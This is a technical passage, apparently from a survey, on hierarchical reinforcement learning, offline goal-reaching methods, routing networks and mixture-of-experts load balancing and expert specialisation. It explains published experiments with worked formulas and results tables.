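HIRO's success does not show which part of its design caused it. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested four possible benefits of hierarchy.

| | Choices that last longer | Choices that mean more |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An episode contains fewer decisions, so information about rewards spreads back faster | Values are easier to learn for movements across the floor than for joint torques |
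| Exploration | Random choices persist for several steps, so the agent travels further | Trying random places is more useful than trying random torques |

Persistence typically takes a randomly moving agent farther from its start. After $T$ independent unit steps along a line, the typical distance from the start is $\sqrt{T}$. If the agent keeps each direction for $c$ steps, it makes $T/c$ independent moves of length $c$, and the typical distance is $c\sqrt{T/c} = \sqrt{cT}$. Over 500 steps, keeping each direction for ten steps raises the typical distance from 22 to 71.

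The researchers used the maze and pushing tasks and two new ones, in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. All subgoals were positions on the floor. They first gave HIRO separate values of $c$ for training and for collecting experience. In Ant Maze and Ant Push, the upper level had to train on transitions longer than one step to do well, but the exact length made no consistent difference. Keeping the same subgoal for longer while exploring tended to help on every task except Ant Maze. Even when HIRO picked a new subgoal at every step, it often made some progress, unlike agents without a hierarchy, so the duration of choices explained only part of the gap between them.

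The next experiment removed the need to explore. A flat agent trained alongside HIRO on a mixture of 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. If subgoals made the training itself easier, this agent should have fallen behind even with good data. It performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze, provided that it used multi-step returns. These replace the one-step Q-learning target with

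$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n}),$$

where $a_{t+n}$ is the action that the current policy would take. (The experiments used the plain sum of the $n$ rewards and discounted only the last term, once.) Information about rewards then travels $n$ steps back in one update, although the agent still chooses every action separately. The best value was $n = 3$. Multi-step returns weren't enough by themselves, since a flat agent that used them without HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

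Two simpler systems then tested whether better exploration could replace the hierarchy. Explore & Exploit trains one agent to reach random positions and another to earn the task's reward. Every few steps while collecting experience, it picks the first agent with probability 0.2 or the second with probability 0.8. Switching Ensemble trains five agents on the task's reward and picks among them with equal probability. Both systems performed about as well as HIRO, except for Explore & Exploit on pushing a block through a maze and Switching Ensemble on Ant Push. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps almost always worked better than picking again at every step. Google's later work on controllers inside a pretrained model also explores through behaviours that last for many steps.

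Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit on these tasks came from exploration. However, the simpler systems still have several parts that take turns in control. Switching Ensemble resembles a hard router that selects a module at random and keeps it for a while. Merging the separate networks into one with several outputs consistently worsened the performance of both systems and HIRO. The results suggest that a system may not need to learn which part should act, but they don't show that a single network would have done as well. Explore & Exploit also relied on human knowledge, because the researchers chose floor positions as the targets to practise.

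The study covered only two-level hierarchies with choices of fixed length. It trained each agent on one task, so it could not measure how well skills transfer to new tasks. It also could not show what happens on much longer tasks, since HIRO's ant tasks lasted only 500 steps.

### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never explores. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchies still have an advantage here, so exploration cannot fully explain why they help. They study goal-reaching, where the recordings contain no rewards and the agent must learn to reach any state from any other. HIQL, a leading hierarchical method, trains one value function by ordinary one-step updates, then uses it to train an upper policy that proposes subgoals and a lower policy that acts.

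In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether flat methods just needed more data. Standard datasets for these problems have 1 to 5 million transitions (recorded steps). The team generated up to a billion for each of four tasks: steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze, moving eight cubes with a robot arm, and solving two button puzzles. None of four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, improved some results but did not master the tasks.

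A simpler problem isolates one cause, the build-up of errors over many updates. In a row of up to 4,096 states, each state has one correct action that moves the agent forward and another that sends it back to the start. With one-step updates, the value of the goal has to pass through thousands of estimates to reach the first state, and each can add an error. If each of 4,096 updates added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the first value would be wrong by 41. If each update covered 64 steps, only 64 would be needed, and the error would be 0.64. In the experiment, one-step learning deteriorated faster than learning with longer updates as the row grew. Its values were much further from the true ones, even though both methods fitted their own training targets about equally well. Larger networks and slower learning gave little or no improvement.

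Multi-step returns shorten this chain but leave the policy flat. A flat policy also has to learn which first step to take toward each distant goal, and that can depend on the layout of the whole maze. A hierarchy makes this easier because the upper policy only has to choose a nearby subgoal and the lower policy only has to reach it.

Park and colleagues tested the two remedies separately. Multi-step returns substantially improved results on many tasks. Training a two-level policy by imitation alone helped on a different set of tasks, and succeeding at all on the eight cubes was hard without a hierarchical policy. They then combined the remedies in a method called SHARSA. Its upper policy proposes several subgoals, a value function trained with multi-step returns picks the best one, and a lower policy trained by imitation chooses the actions. SHARSA, including a variant with a second value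 function, was the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

These results support a training benefit that barely appeared in the 2019 ant experiments. Task length may explain the difference, since an episode in the giant humanoid maze can last 4,000 steps. The amount of data needed also varies by task. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) found the standard 4 million transitions sufficient for that maze but used a billion for the eight-cube task and the larger puzzle.

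Longer returns have a drawback, because they treat the recorded actions as good ones. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ant in a large maze reached 50% success after 300,000 training steps with 20-step returns and after 500,000 with 5-step returns. The final success rate was the same. But on a small button puzzle with recordings of undirected play, increasing the return length from 10 to 20 steps cut success from 93.0% to 26.2%.

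Another way to shorten the chain is to split each route in half. The value of a 1,024-step route comes from the values of two 512-step routes, and so on, reaching single steps after ten rounds of halving. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) used midpoint splits to reach 71% success on a task with three cubes, about 1.7 times the rate of the best version of an earlier divide-and-conquer method.

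### Training with subgoals and acting without them

If a hierarchy mainly makes learning easier, the agent may not need it once training is over. Zhou and Kao identify two ways nearby subgoals help a policy learn. First, nearby subgoals make it easier to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. At 500 steps from the goal, getting one step closer raises the value by only 0.00007, which is easily lost among estimation errors. At 25 steps, it raises the value by 0.0079, over a hundred times as much.

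To test this explanation, they trained a flat policy but judged its actions by their progress towards a subgoal. In the large ant maze, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat policy trained in the usual way and 90% for HIQL. Clearer values therefore explained only part of the gap. The second advantage comes from the recordings, where an action is usually a good way to reach a state that came soon afterwards but often a poor way to reach one that came much later.

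Their method, SAW, first trains a policy on nearby goals only. It then trains a flat policy for distant goals to imitate what the first policy would do for a subgoal $w$ on the way. The subgoals come from the recordings, and the training gives each one a weight of

$$e^{\beta A}, \qquad A = V(w,g) - V(s,g),$$

so subgoals that make more progress towards the goal $g$ count for more. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly progress affects the weight. Once trained, the flat policy acts without any subgoals. HIQL, by contrast, has to generate a subgoal while it runs. It failed to learn when its subgoals were full states, and compressing them loses detail that the lower policy may need.

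Training on distant goals can also damage a policy's ability to reach near ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) gave trained policies a perfect planner that set only nearby subgoals. Policies trained by imitation still did much worse if their training had included distant goals. The drop was smaller for policies trained with values.

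Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how much information a goal gives about the next action. For example, suppose the recordings show three cubes being moved in all six possible orders equally often. The final arrangement gives no information about which cube to move first, which leaves $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. A subgoal recorded just after the first cube has moved removes that uncertainty. A policy trained mostly on final arrangements can learn to choose actions that depend little on its goal, even when the goal is close.

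Their remedy, S²AW, adds a term to SAW that makes the flat policy respond to changes in the current state as the policy trained on nearby goals does. The table shows success rates averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Best of five standard flat methods | HIQL (hierarchical) | SAW (flat) | S²AW (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 83% | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| Ant, giant maze | 16% | 65% | 73% | 87% |
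| Humanoid, giant maze | 3% | 12% | 35% | 39% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 3% | 4% | 30% |
| Drawers, windows and buttons | 51% | 38% | 63% | 74% |
| Small button puzzle | 95% | 12% | 9% | 15% |

A flat policy can therefore match or beat this hierarchy in the giant mazes, but only if its training uses subgoals. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that part of S²AW's gain in the mazes may come from a different network design. In the small puzzle, however, an ordinary flat method did far better than any method that used subgoals.

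Hierarchical methods have also continued to improve. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a route repeatedly until the next target is close enough to reach, instead of always using two levels. This method scored 37.5 overall on a set of tasks, compared with HIQL's 23.2, with most of the gain in long mazes. But longer chunks of action don't always help. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) scored 93% in the large ant maze, compared with HIQL's 88%, but both scored 68% in the giant one.

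The strongest maze results come from planning action sequences of variable length. *HorizonFlow* (2026) generates such a sequence, takes only the first action, and then plans again, which avoids the loss from commitment seen in the four rooms. It succeeded 86.9% of the time in the giant ant maze and 94.7% in the giant humanoid maze. When the sequences always had the maximum length, these rates fell to 13.9% and 45.3%.

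### Bounds on the cost of learning

Theory can specify when options make learning cheaper, at least when someone has already supplied them. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, measure this cost by regret, the reward that an agent loses while learning compared with always following the best policy. They compare two versions of the same algorithm, one choosing among primitive actions and the other among fixed options. The upper bound on regret is eventually no higher with options if

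$$\frac{D_O \sqrt{S} + T_{\max}}{D \sqrt{S\, \tau_{\min}}} \leq 1.$$

$S$ is the number of states. $D$ is the average time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to get between, and $D_O$ is the same quantity with options. $T_{\max}$ is the longest time an option can last, and $\tau_{\min}$ is the shortest average duration of any option. Long options help by reducing the number of decisions, but hurt if they make some states much harder to reach.

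The condition assumes that the options still allow the best policy, that there are no more options than primitive actions, and that every option has a maximum duration. If the options exclude the best policy, the agent loses reward at every step, however much it learns. Without a maximum duration, the bound for options eventually becomes worse than the bound for primitive actions. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this reflects a weakness of options or only of the proof.

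They illustrate the tradeoff on a grid with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Each option moves in one direction for a random number of steps between 1 and $m$. On a large grid, the ratio of the two bounds is roughly

$$\left( 1 + \frac{2m^2}{d} \right) \sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}.$$

For $d = 400$, options of up to 10 steps reduce the bound to 64% of its value for primitive actions, while options of up to 40 steps double it. The best maximum length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. In simulations, the measured regret also fell and then rose as $m$ increased. Options that always move exactly $m$ steps never satisfy the condition, because the agent may have no direct way to reach the next cell.

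These savings don't require any part of the problem to repeat. In 2020, Zheng Wen and colleagues analysed savings that do, which arise when sub-problems recur with the same rewards and transitions. Learning becomes easier when a large problem contains only a few distinct sub-problems, each much smaller than the whole. In a building of 100 identical rooms with 25 cells each, for example, an agent can learn to move around 25 cells instead of 2,500. But it has to know that the rooms are identical before it can use experience from one room in another.

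## Routing networks: learning the modules and the router together

An agent can reuse what it learned in one room only if it knows which other rooms are similar to it. Multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, poses a similar problem, though the tasks usually overlap only partly. Sharing parameters between related tasks gives each parameter more training data and helps the tasks improve one another, which is called transfer. If the tasks conflict, their updates to the shared parameters partly cancel out, which is called interference. Engineers usually decide in advance which layers the tasks will share. In *Routing Networks*, Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer (2017) instead trained a router to decide while the modules were still learning.

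Routing networks descend from the mixture of experts, which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and others proposed in 1991 with soft routing. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the sparse version, which runs only the top few experts and adds noise to the scores so that others are sometimes chosen. A routing network makes several hard choices in a row, so it has to learn how to chain modules together as well as which ones to use.

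### Routing as a decision process

A routing network processes an input in rounds. The state has three parts: the current activation $v$ (the vector of numbers computed so far), the task label $t$ and the number of the round $i$. The action $a$ is the choice of a module $f_a$, which transforms the activation:

$$(v, t, i) \;\xrightarrow{\;a\;}\; (f_a(v),\, t,\, i+1).$$

The router can also pass, which leaves the activation unchanged and moves on to the next round. After the last round, the reward is +1 if the network classified the input correctly and −1 otherwise. Rosenbaum and colleagues also tried a small extra reward for choosing modules the router already used often, to encourage sharing, but it made little difference to accuracy.

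Suppose an image passes through modules 3, 1 and 2. The network computes a loss by comparing its answer with the correct label. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output back to the input, then updates only those three modules. The router makes discrete choices, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead, from a record of the states, actions and rewards. With REINFORCE, for example, a correct answer makes all three choices more likely next time.

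This decision process is unusual because its actions keep changing. Module 3 computes something different after every update, so a choice that was poor early in training may be good later. Old experience goes out of date, as HIRO's records did when its ant learned to walk. Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded in 2019 that routing networks can't store and reuse old experience. They also acknowledged that treating modules as the actions of an MDP works in practice but has no theoretical justification, because an MDP requires a fixed set of actions.

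### One router per task

The 2017 experiments used a small image classifier with four convolutional layers shared by all tasks, followed by three routed layers. Each routed layer had as many modules as there were tasks, so with 20 tasks the network had $20^3 = 8{,}000$ possible routes.

The most successful version had a separate router for each task. Each router was a table of probabilities, with a row for every layer and a column for every module, and did not depend on the image. By the end of training, nearly all the probability in each row was on one module, so all the images of a task took the same route. The routers learned with the weighted policy learner (WPL), a policy-gradient method for several agents that learn at once. They need such a method because a module's value to one task depends on which other tasks are training it.

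The table gives final test accuracies, averaged over three runs. The CIFAR-100 tasks are natural groups of five classes, such as types of flower, while the mini-ImageNet tasks are random groups of five. Each MNIST task requires telling one handwritten digit from the other nine. Cross-stitch networks, the main competing method, keep one network per task and learn weights for mixing their activations.

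| Method | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Mini-ImageNet, 10 tasks | MNIST, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, one router per task | 60% | 57% | 99% |
| Cross-stitch network | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| Separate last layer for each task | 49% | 51% | 95% |
| Three separate layers for each task | 42% | 48% | 96% |

Routing's lead was smallest on mini-ImageNet, where the classes are grouped randomly and the tasks therefore have less to share. On MNIST, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time, so the cross-stitch network learned nothing useful there. Routing also trained faster on CIFAR-100, taking 5.6 hours compared with about 38 for the cross-stitch network, because a hard router runs and updates only one module per layer.

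The routes differed from the usual design, in which tasks share early layers and separate later. On MNIST, the ten tasks used seven modules in the first routed layer, four in the second and five in the third.

Much of this success depended on the task labels, which left the routers only 60 choices to learn on CIFAR-100, three for each of 20 tasks. A single router that also read the activations reached 44%, and it often sent every task to the same one or two modules. A version that learned which of several routers should handle each image reached 41%, and a soft mixture of the modules reached 35%.

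### Training a hard choice

Policy gradients are one way to train a router. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) uses an algorithm based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a method for problems where part of the data is hidden. Here, the hidden part is which module should handle each example. The algorithm alternates between assigning examples to modules and training on those assignments.

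In the assignment step, the algorithm samples a few modules for an example from the router's probabilities and compares them with the example's current module. It keeps the one with the highest product

$$p(y \mid x, a, \theta)\; p(a \mid x, \phi),$$

where the first factor is the probability that module $a$ gives to the correct answer $y$ and the second is the router's probability of choosing $a$. If the router gives two modules probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and they give the correct answer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the products are 0.07 and 0.12, so the example goes to the second module. In the training step, the assignments stay fixed for many gradient updates. Each module learns to handle its own examples, and the router learns to predict the assignments.

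Kirsch and colleagues compared training methods on a language model that picked modules at every word. The table gives perplexity on the test text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 230 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 230 words.

| Training method | 1 of 5 modules | 1 of 15 modules | 3 of 5 modules | 3 of 15 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 236.8 | 229.7 | 236.3 | 246.5 |
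| REINFORCE | 240.5 | 240.8 | 267.6 | 274.1 |
| Sparse mixture with noise | 338.3 | 422.6 | not tested | not tested |

A model that always used the same three modules scored 241.3, so one well-chosen module did better than three fixed ones while using about a third of the computation. On CIFAR-10 image classification, however, the modular network fitted the training images better than an ordinary network but did no better on new ones.

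A third approach is a differentiable relaxation, the smooth random approximation mentioned in the background section. The Gumbel-softmax method, for example, uses random weights that fall almost entirely on one module, so backpropagation can train the router along with the modules. Rosenbaum and colleagues ran a test with known rewards, which let them calculate the correct gradient. They found that Gumbel-softmax estimates varied much less than policy-gradient estimates but had a larger average error.

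In complete routing networks, the relaxations behaved much like policy gradients, and Rosenbaum and colleagues found in 2019 that Q-learning outperformed both when it had task labels. The gap grew with the number of routed layers. They attribute the gap to how the methods explore. If two modules are almost equally good for a task, a policy-gradient router may choose them with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so the task trains both and interferes with whatever else they are learning. A Q-learning router that explores 10% of the time picks the slightly worse module only 5% of the time. A variant of REINFORCE that usually took the best-looking choice behaved more like Q-learning, which supports this explanation. WPL also tends to settle on one choice, and it was the best of the policy-gradient methods.

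### How a router collapses

Collapse affects modules for much the same reason it affects options. The 2019 paper illustrates it with data from two straight lines and three modules, called red, yellow and green, each also a line. Ideally, the router would learn to use one module for each line in the data.

The illustration has no numbers, so suppose the lines in the data have slopes of 1 and 3, and the modules start with slopes of −2 (red), 7 (yellow) and 0 (green). If all lines pass through the origin and $x^2$ averages 1, a module's mean squared error on a line is the square of the difference between their slopes.

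| Module | Starting slope | Error on the line with slope 1 | Error on the line with slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −2 | 9 | 25 |
| Yellow | 7 | 36 | 16 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 9 |

1. Green has the smallest error on both lines, so the router learns to send it every point.
2. Green therefore receives nearly all the training. Points from the two lines pull it in different directions, and it settles at the average slope of 2, with an error of 1 on each line.
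3. Red and yellow have hardly changed, so green now looks better by an even wider margin on the steeper line.
4. The router has no reason to switch, although two modules could have brought the error to 0.

To escape, the router would have to make a long run of choices that look like mistakes. If each update moves a module a tenth of the way towards the right slope, yellow needs 14 updates on the steeper line before its error there falls below 1, and green would have given a better reward every time. The router's estimates are accurate at each moment, but they don't include how much yellow could improve with training.

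Even after a neglected module has become the better choice, the router can be slow to return to it. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse routers that use softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. With two modules, if the neglected one has probability $p$ and an advantage of $a$, gradient descent changes its probability at the rate

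$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2a\, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

One factor of $p$ arises because the gradient on the module's score is proportional to how much the router uses the module. The other arises because changing the score of an unlikely module barely changes its probability. Recovering from a probability of 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as long as recovering from 1%. In a simplified model where the experts also keep learning, Xu and colleagues prove that no probability reaches zero, but near-collapse can still last a long time.

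Rosenbaum and colleagues tried several remedies in 2019. In a network that learned to assign images to routers, routing collapsed within ten passes through the data under nearly every training method. The exceptions were WPL and advantage learning, which scores each module relative to the average of the router's current choices. That average rises as the modules improve, so general progress during training doesn't favour the module already in use. Rewarding the router for variety had no visible effect on image tasks, and on a language task it sped up learning but did not make the choices more varied. The collapsed image networks still performed as well as an ordinary network, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

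### Instability and overfitting

At the start of training, the router chooses at random among modules that don't yet compute anything useful. There is no reliable way to credit a particular module for a correct answer, and each module's mix of inputs changes so much that one update may undo another. Some networks never get past this stage. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that giving the router a lower learning rate than the modules often helped. Training on easy examples first can also work, if the data have a natural order of difficulty.

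Training was least stable when a single router made every choice without task labels. When this router received only the activations, it did no better than chance on CIFAR-100. On a language task with three possible answers, it scored 0% because it converged on a fourth output that existed only for technical reasons. With a separate router for each layer, Q-learning and advantage learning made progress without collapsing, but accuracy stayed about 30% below that of networks given task labels.

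Among optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, plain stochastic gradient descent consistently did best, while more sophisticated ones could fail completely. Many of these keep running averages of past gradients for each parameter. In a routing network, a module's gradient depends on which module comes next, so an average from one route can be misleading on another. A reward of +1 or −1 also worked better than the negative of the loss, although the loss contains more information. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest that a few examples with very large losses may have too much influence on the router.

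Overfitting is the opposite problem to collapse. The 2019 paper gives an example with noisy points around a single line and three modules that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. A router that can chain up to three of them can produce 19 different slopes, including 0.64, 0.8 and 0.9. If the true slope is 0.8, the router can fit the noise instead of the line by sending points that lie slightly high through the route for 0.9 and points that lie slightly low through the route for 0.64.

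In a test on language inference, a routed network and an ordinary one both reached over 99.5% accuracy on the training data, but the routed network was about 10% less accurate on new data. Routing by task label alone prevents this overfitting because the route can't adapt to individual examples. Training the router and the modules on separate parts of the data was another possible remedy, but it reduced accuracy.

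A routing network therefore has to divide its inputs finely enough to limit interference, but not so finely that each route learns from only a few examples. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this the flexibility dilemma and expect it in any modular system that treats different inputs differently. Language models have an advantage because their very large datasets can provide plenty of examples for even a rarely used expert.

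### Load balancing in language models

Current mixture-of-experts models avoid collapse mainly by spreading tokens more evenly over the experts. Balance also matters for speed, since the experts often run on different processors and an overloaded one holds up the rest. The standard method adds a penalty to the training loss. In the form given by *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the penalty for $n$ experts is

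$$L_{\text{aux}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of selections that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if both quantities are even and 4 if one expert gets everything. The fractions are counts, so they provide no gradient. Training acts through the probabilities and pushes hardest against the busiest experts.

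If the penalty is too strong, it can send tokens away from the experts that handle them best. It also affects every expert's routing weights, whether or not the router selected that expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that such penalties made the directions the router uses to tell experts apart nearly three times as similar.

Another method leaves the loss alone and gives each expert a bias $b_i$. The router selects the experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the ordinary score, and after each batch of data the biases change by a small fixed amount:

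$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n - n_i).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar n$ is the average. Suppose a busy expert scores 0.50 for some token and an idle one scores 0.47. With $u = 0.001$, the gap closes by 0.002 per batch, so the idle expert overtakes after 16 batches. The bias affects only which experts run, and the weights for mixing their outputs still come from the original scores.

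DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, made this its main balancing method. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the model also keeps a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, contrary to the common belief that it has none. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's next model combines the two methods in the same way.

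The amount of text over which a model balances its experts affects what they can learn. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) points out that balancing within a single text works against specialisation because it forces closely related tokens onto different experts. On a page of computer code, for instance, experts for poetry would have to process a share of the tokens. Balancing over a large batch from many sources lets an expert handle much of one text and little of another, but the processors then have to exchange their counts of tokens per expert. Designers can also balance the load between processors while letting it vary among the experts on each one.

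Experts can be used equally without having specialised. A router that chose at random would balance the load almost perfectly, but nothing would lead its experts to specialise.

### What modules specialise in

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested specialisation on artificial data with a known ideal division of labour. In the simplest version, each example contains two inputs and a rule number, and each rule combines the inputs with its own weights. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, so each module could specialise in one. The networks that had to learn which module to use did so by soft routing.

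They measured collapse partly by how little the least active module was used. For $R$ modules, the score is $1 - R \min_m p(m)$, where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the work. If four modules have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the score is $1 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. They also measured how much the choice of module revealed about the rule.

Across about 20,000 trained models with 2 to 32 rules, networks with one module assigned to each rule by hand usually performed best. Networks that learned the assignment only slightly outperformed a single undivided network. They specialised more than random assignment would, but far less than they could have, and collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules increased. Restricting the router to the rule number, the only information it needed, helped only slightly. Training did not find the ideal solution, even though the networks could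 represent it.

In large language models, nobody knows the ideal division in advance, so researchers have to infer each expert's role. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) collected the texts where an expert changed the model's internal state most and had another language model describe what those texts had in common. They then tested whether the description could separate new texts that strongly activated the expert from texts that activated other experts in the same layer. In the layers they studied in three models, most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

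The experts' roles were narrower than subjects such as biology but broader than single words. One expert supplied the endings of chemical and biological words, and another closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In the later layers of OLMoE, a small open model, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, as expected if they perform precise operations instead of covering broad subjects.

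To check the descriptions, they wrote sentences that should activate a particular expert, such as one ending in "the elephant in the room" for an expert that should promote "room". For 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, the intended expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the target word. For sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it at all in 80% of cases. The test did not remove any experts, so it doesn't show whether others could have replaced them.

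Experts also specialise by language to some extent, though the degree varies considerably between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly two models used each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Nemotron model with 128 experts, 18 were used more for Hebrew, 16 were used more for English, and 94 showed no clear difference. In a Qwen model, 56% of the experts were used more for one of the two languages.

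Other researchers doubt that experts correspond to fields of knowledge. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the most used in more than 80% of subject areas. This fits the findings of Herbst and colleagues, because an expert that completes common grammatical patterns would be useful in every subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal activations, which need not match human categories. In a simplified analysis, load balancing leads the router to ignore features that the tokens in a batch share, since these would send all the tokens to the same experts. The router then divides the tokens by their differences.

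### Learned, fixed and random routers

If the router learns a useful division, replacing it with a fixed or random router should make the model worse. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained small language models with eight experts per layer, two of which ran for each token. One version had an ordinary learned router. Another had a router with random weights that never changed. A third had no separate router and used eight numbers from the token's activation as the experts' scores. The last modular version picked new experts at random every time. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text, and the other two columns give perplexity.

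| Router | HellaSwag accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 38.5% | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Fixed random weights | 38.9% | 20.1 | 27.0 |
| Part of the activation | 39.0% | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| New random choice each time | 32.8% | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| No experts | 33.3% | 31.6 | 33.6 |

Choosing experts at random each time removed the whole benefit of having them, while a fixed router performed almost as well as a learned one. A fixed router still sends similar activations to similar experts, so the model can learn to route through the earlier layers, which learn to produce activations that reach the right experts. Using part of the activation directly to choose the expert also spread the tokens more evenly than the learned router did, without any balancing loss. The models were small, so the results may not hold at the scale of commercial ones.

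Some large models, such as DeepSeek-V4, use fixed routing in some layers. Its first few mixture-of-experts layers assign experts by a predefined function of the token's identity, so a given token always goes to the same experts there. This might be acceptable because, in the first two layers of the small models, most tokens went to about two experts whichever method chose them, possibly because early activations contain too little information for finer choices.

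*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* tested a router that is partway between learned and fixed. The router keeps a running average of the tokens each expert has received and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are most similar to it. Of the methods tested, this one balanced the load across experts most evenly, with only a modest rise in perplexity.

How much good routing helps also depends on what the rest of the network can do alone. *VR-JEPA* (2026) replaced the learned router in a trained video-reasoning model with random choices, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on familiar kinds of problem and 1.3 on new ones. A shared network in that model processes every input, and using it without any experts was nearly as good as random routing.

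All these routers make a new choice for every token. In *Affinity Is Not Enough*, Wong (2026) argues that this fails when a text changes subject. In a toy experiment with four experts, the router had to choose the right expert for the next subject just before a switch. An ordinary router gave that expert a probability of 0.006. Adding a decaying memory of earlier inputs raised this to 0.30, and also adding a prediction of the next input raised it to 0.75. Prediction without memory did not help, because the last input before a switch looked like any other. However, the toy router received only one input at a time, while in most large language models the router's input already contains information from earlier tokens.

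## Google's internal controllers: options found inside a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning for language models, like mixture-of-experts routing, usually makes a new choice at every token. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for longer-lasting choices inside a model trained to predict an agent's next action. An agent's next action is easier to predict if you know its goal, so the team at Google suspected that such a model already represents subgoals in its internal activations. If so, a system could find its options in recordings of behavior, without any reward, and avoid the collapse that often affects options trained on reward alone.

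### A reward that random actions almost never reach

In both of the paper's environments, an agent has to visit coloured cells in a set order. In the first, the agent has up to 100 steps on a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours and four walls in random positions. In the second, a simulated ant has up to 500 steps on a 4-by-4 grid with four colours and one wall. The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode.

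The training data are recordings of expert agents solving tasks shorter than the test tasks. They contain observations and actions, but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. In the gridworld, a subgoal is a pair of colours to visit one after the other. With the four pairs labelled A to D, each of the 16 training tasks is a sequence of three pairs, such as A-C-B. The test task, A-B-C-D-A-B, is twice as long, and none of its five transitions between pairs appear in the training tasks. For the ant, each subgoal is a single colour. The training tasks are sequences of three colours, and the test task is a sequence of four in which every transition is new.

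The base model learns to predict the expert's next action and, to varying degrees, the next observation from everything up to that point. It is a six-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models) for the gridworld and an eight-layer recurrent network for the ant.

Sampling actions from the pretrained model completes a test task only about once in a million attempts. For comparison, a model that made each of five unfamiliar transitions with probability 0.06 would make all five about once in 1.3 million attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to fine-tune the model with a variant of GRPO, a policy-gradient method widely used for language models. It compares the reward $R$ of each attempt with the average $\bar R$ of its batch:

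$$A = \frac{R - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every $A$ is 0 and the model learns nothing. At one success per million attempts, only about one batch of 1,024 in a thousand would contain a success.

### Subgoals in the activations

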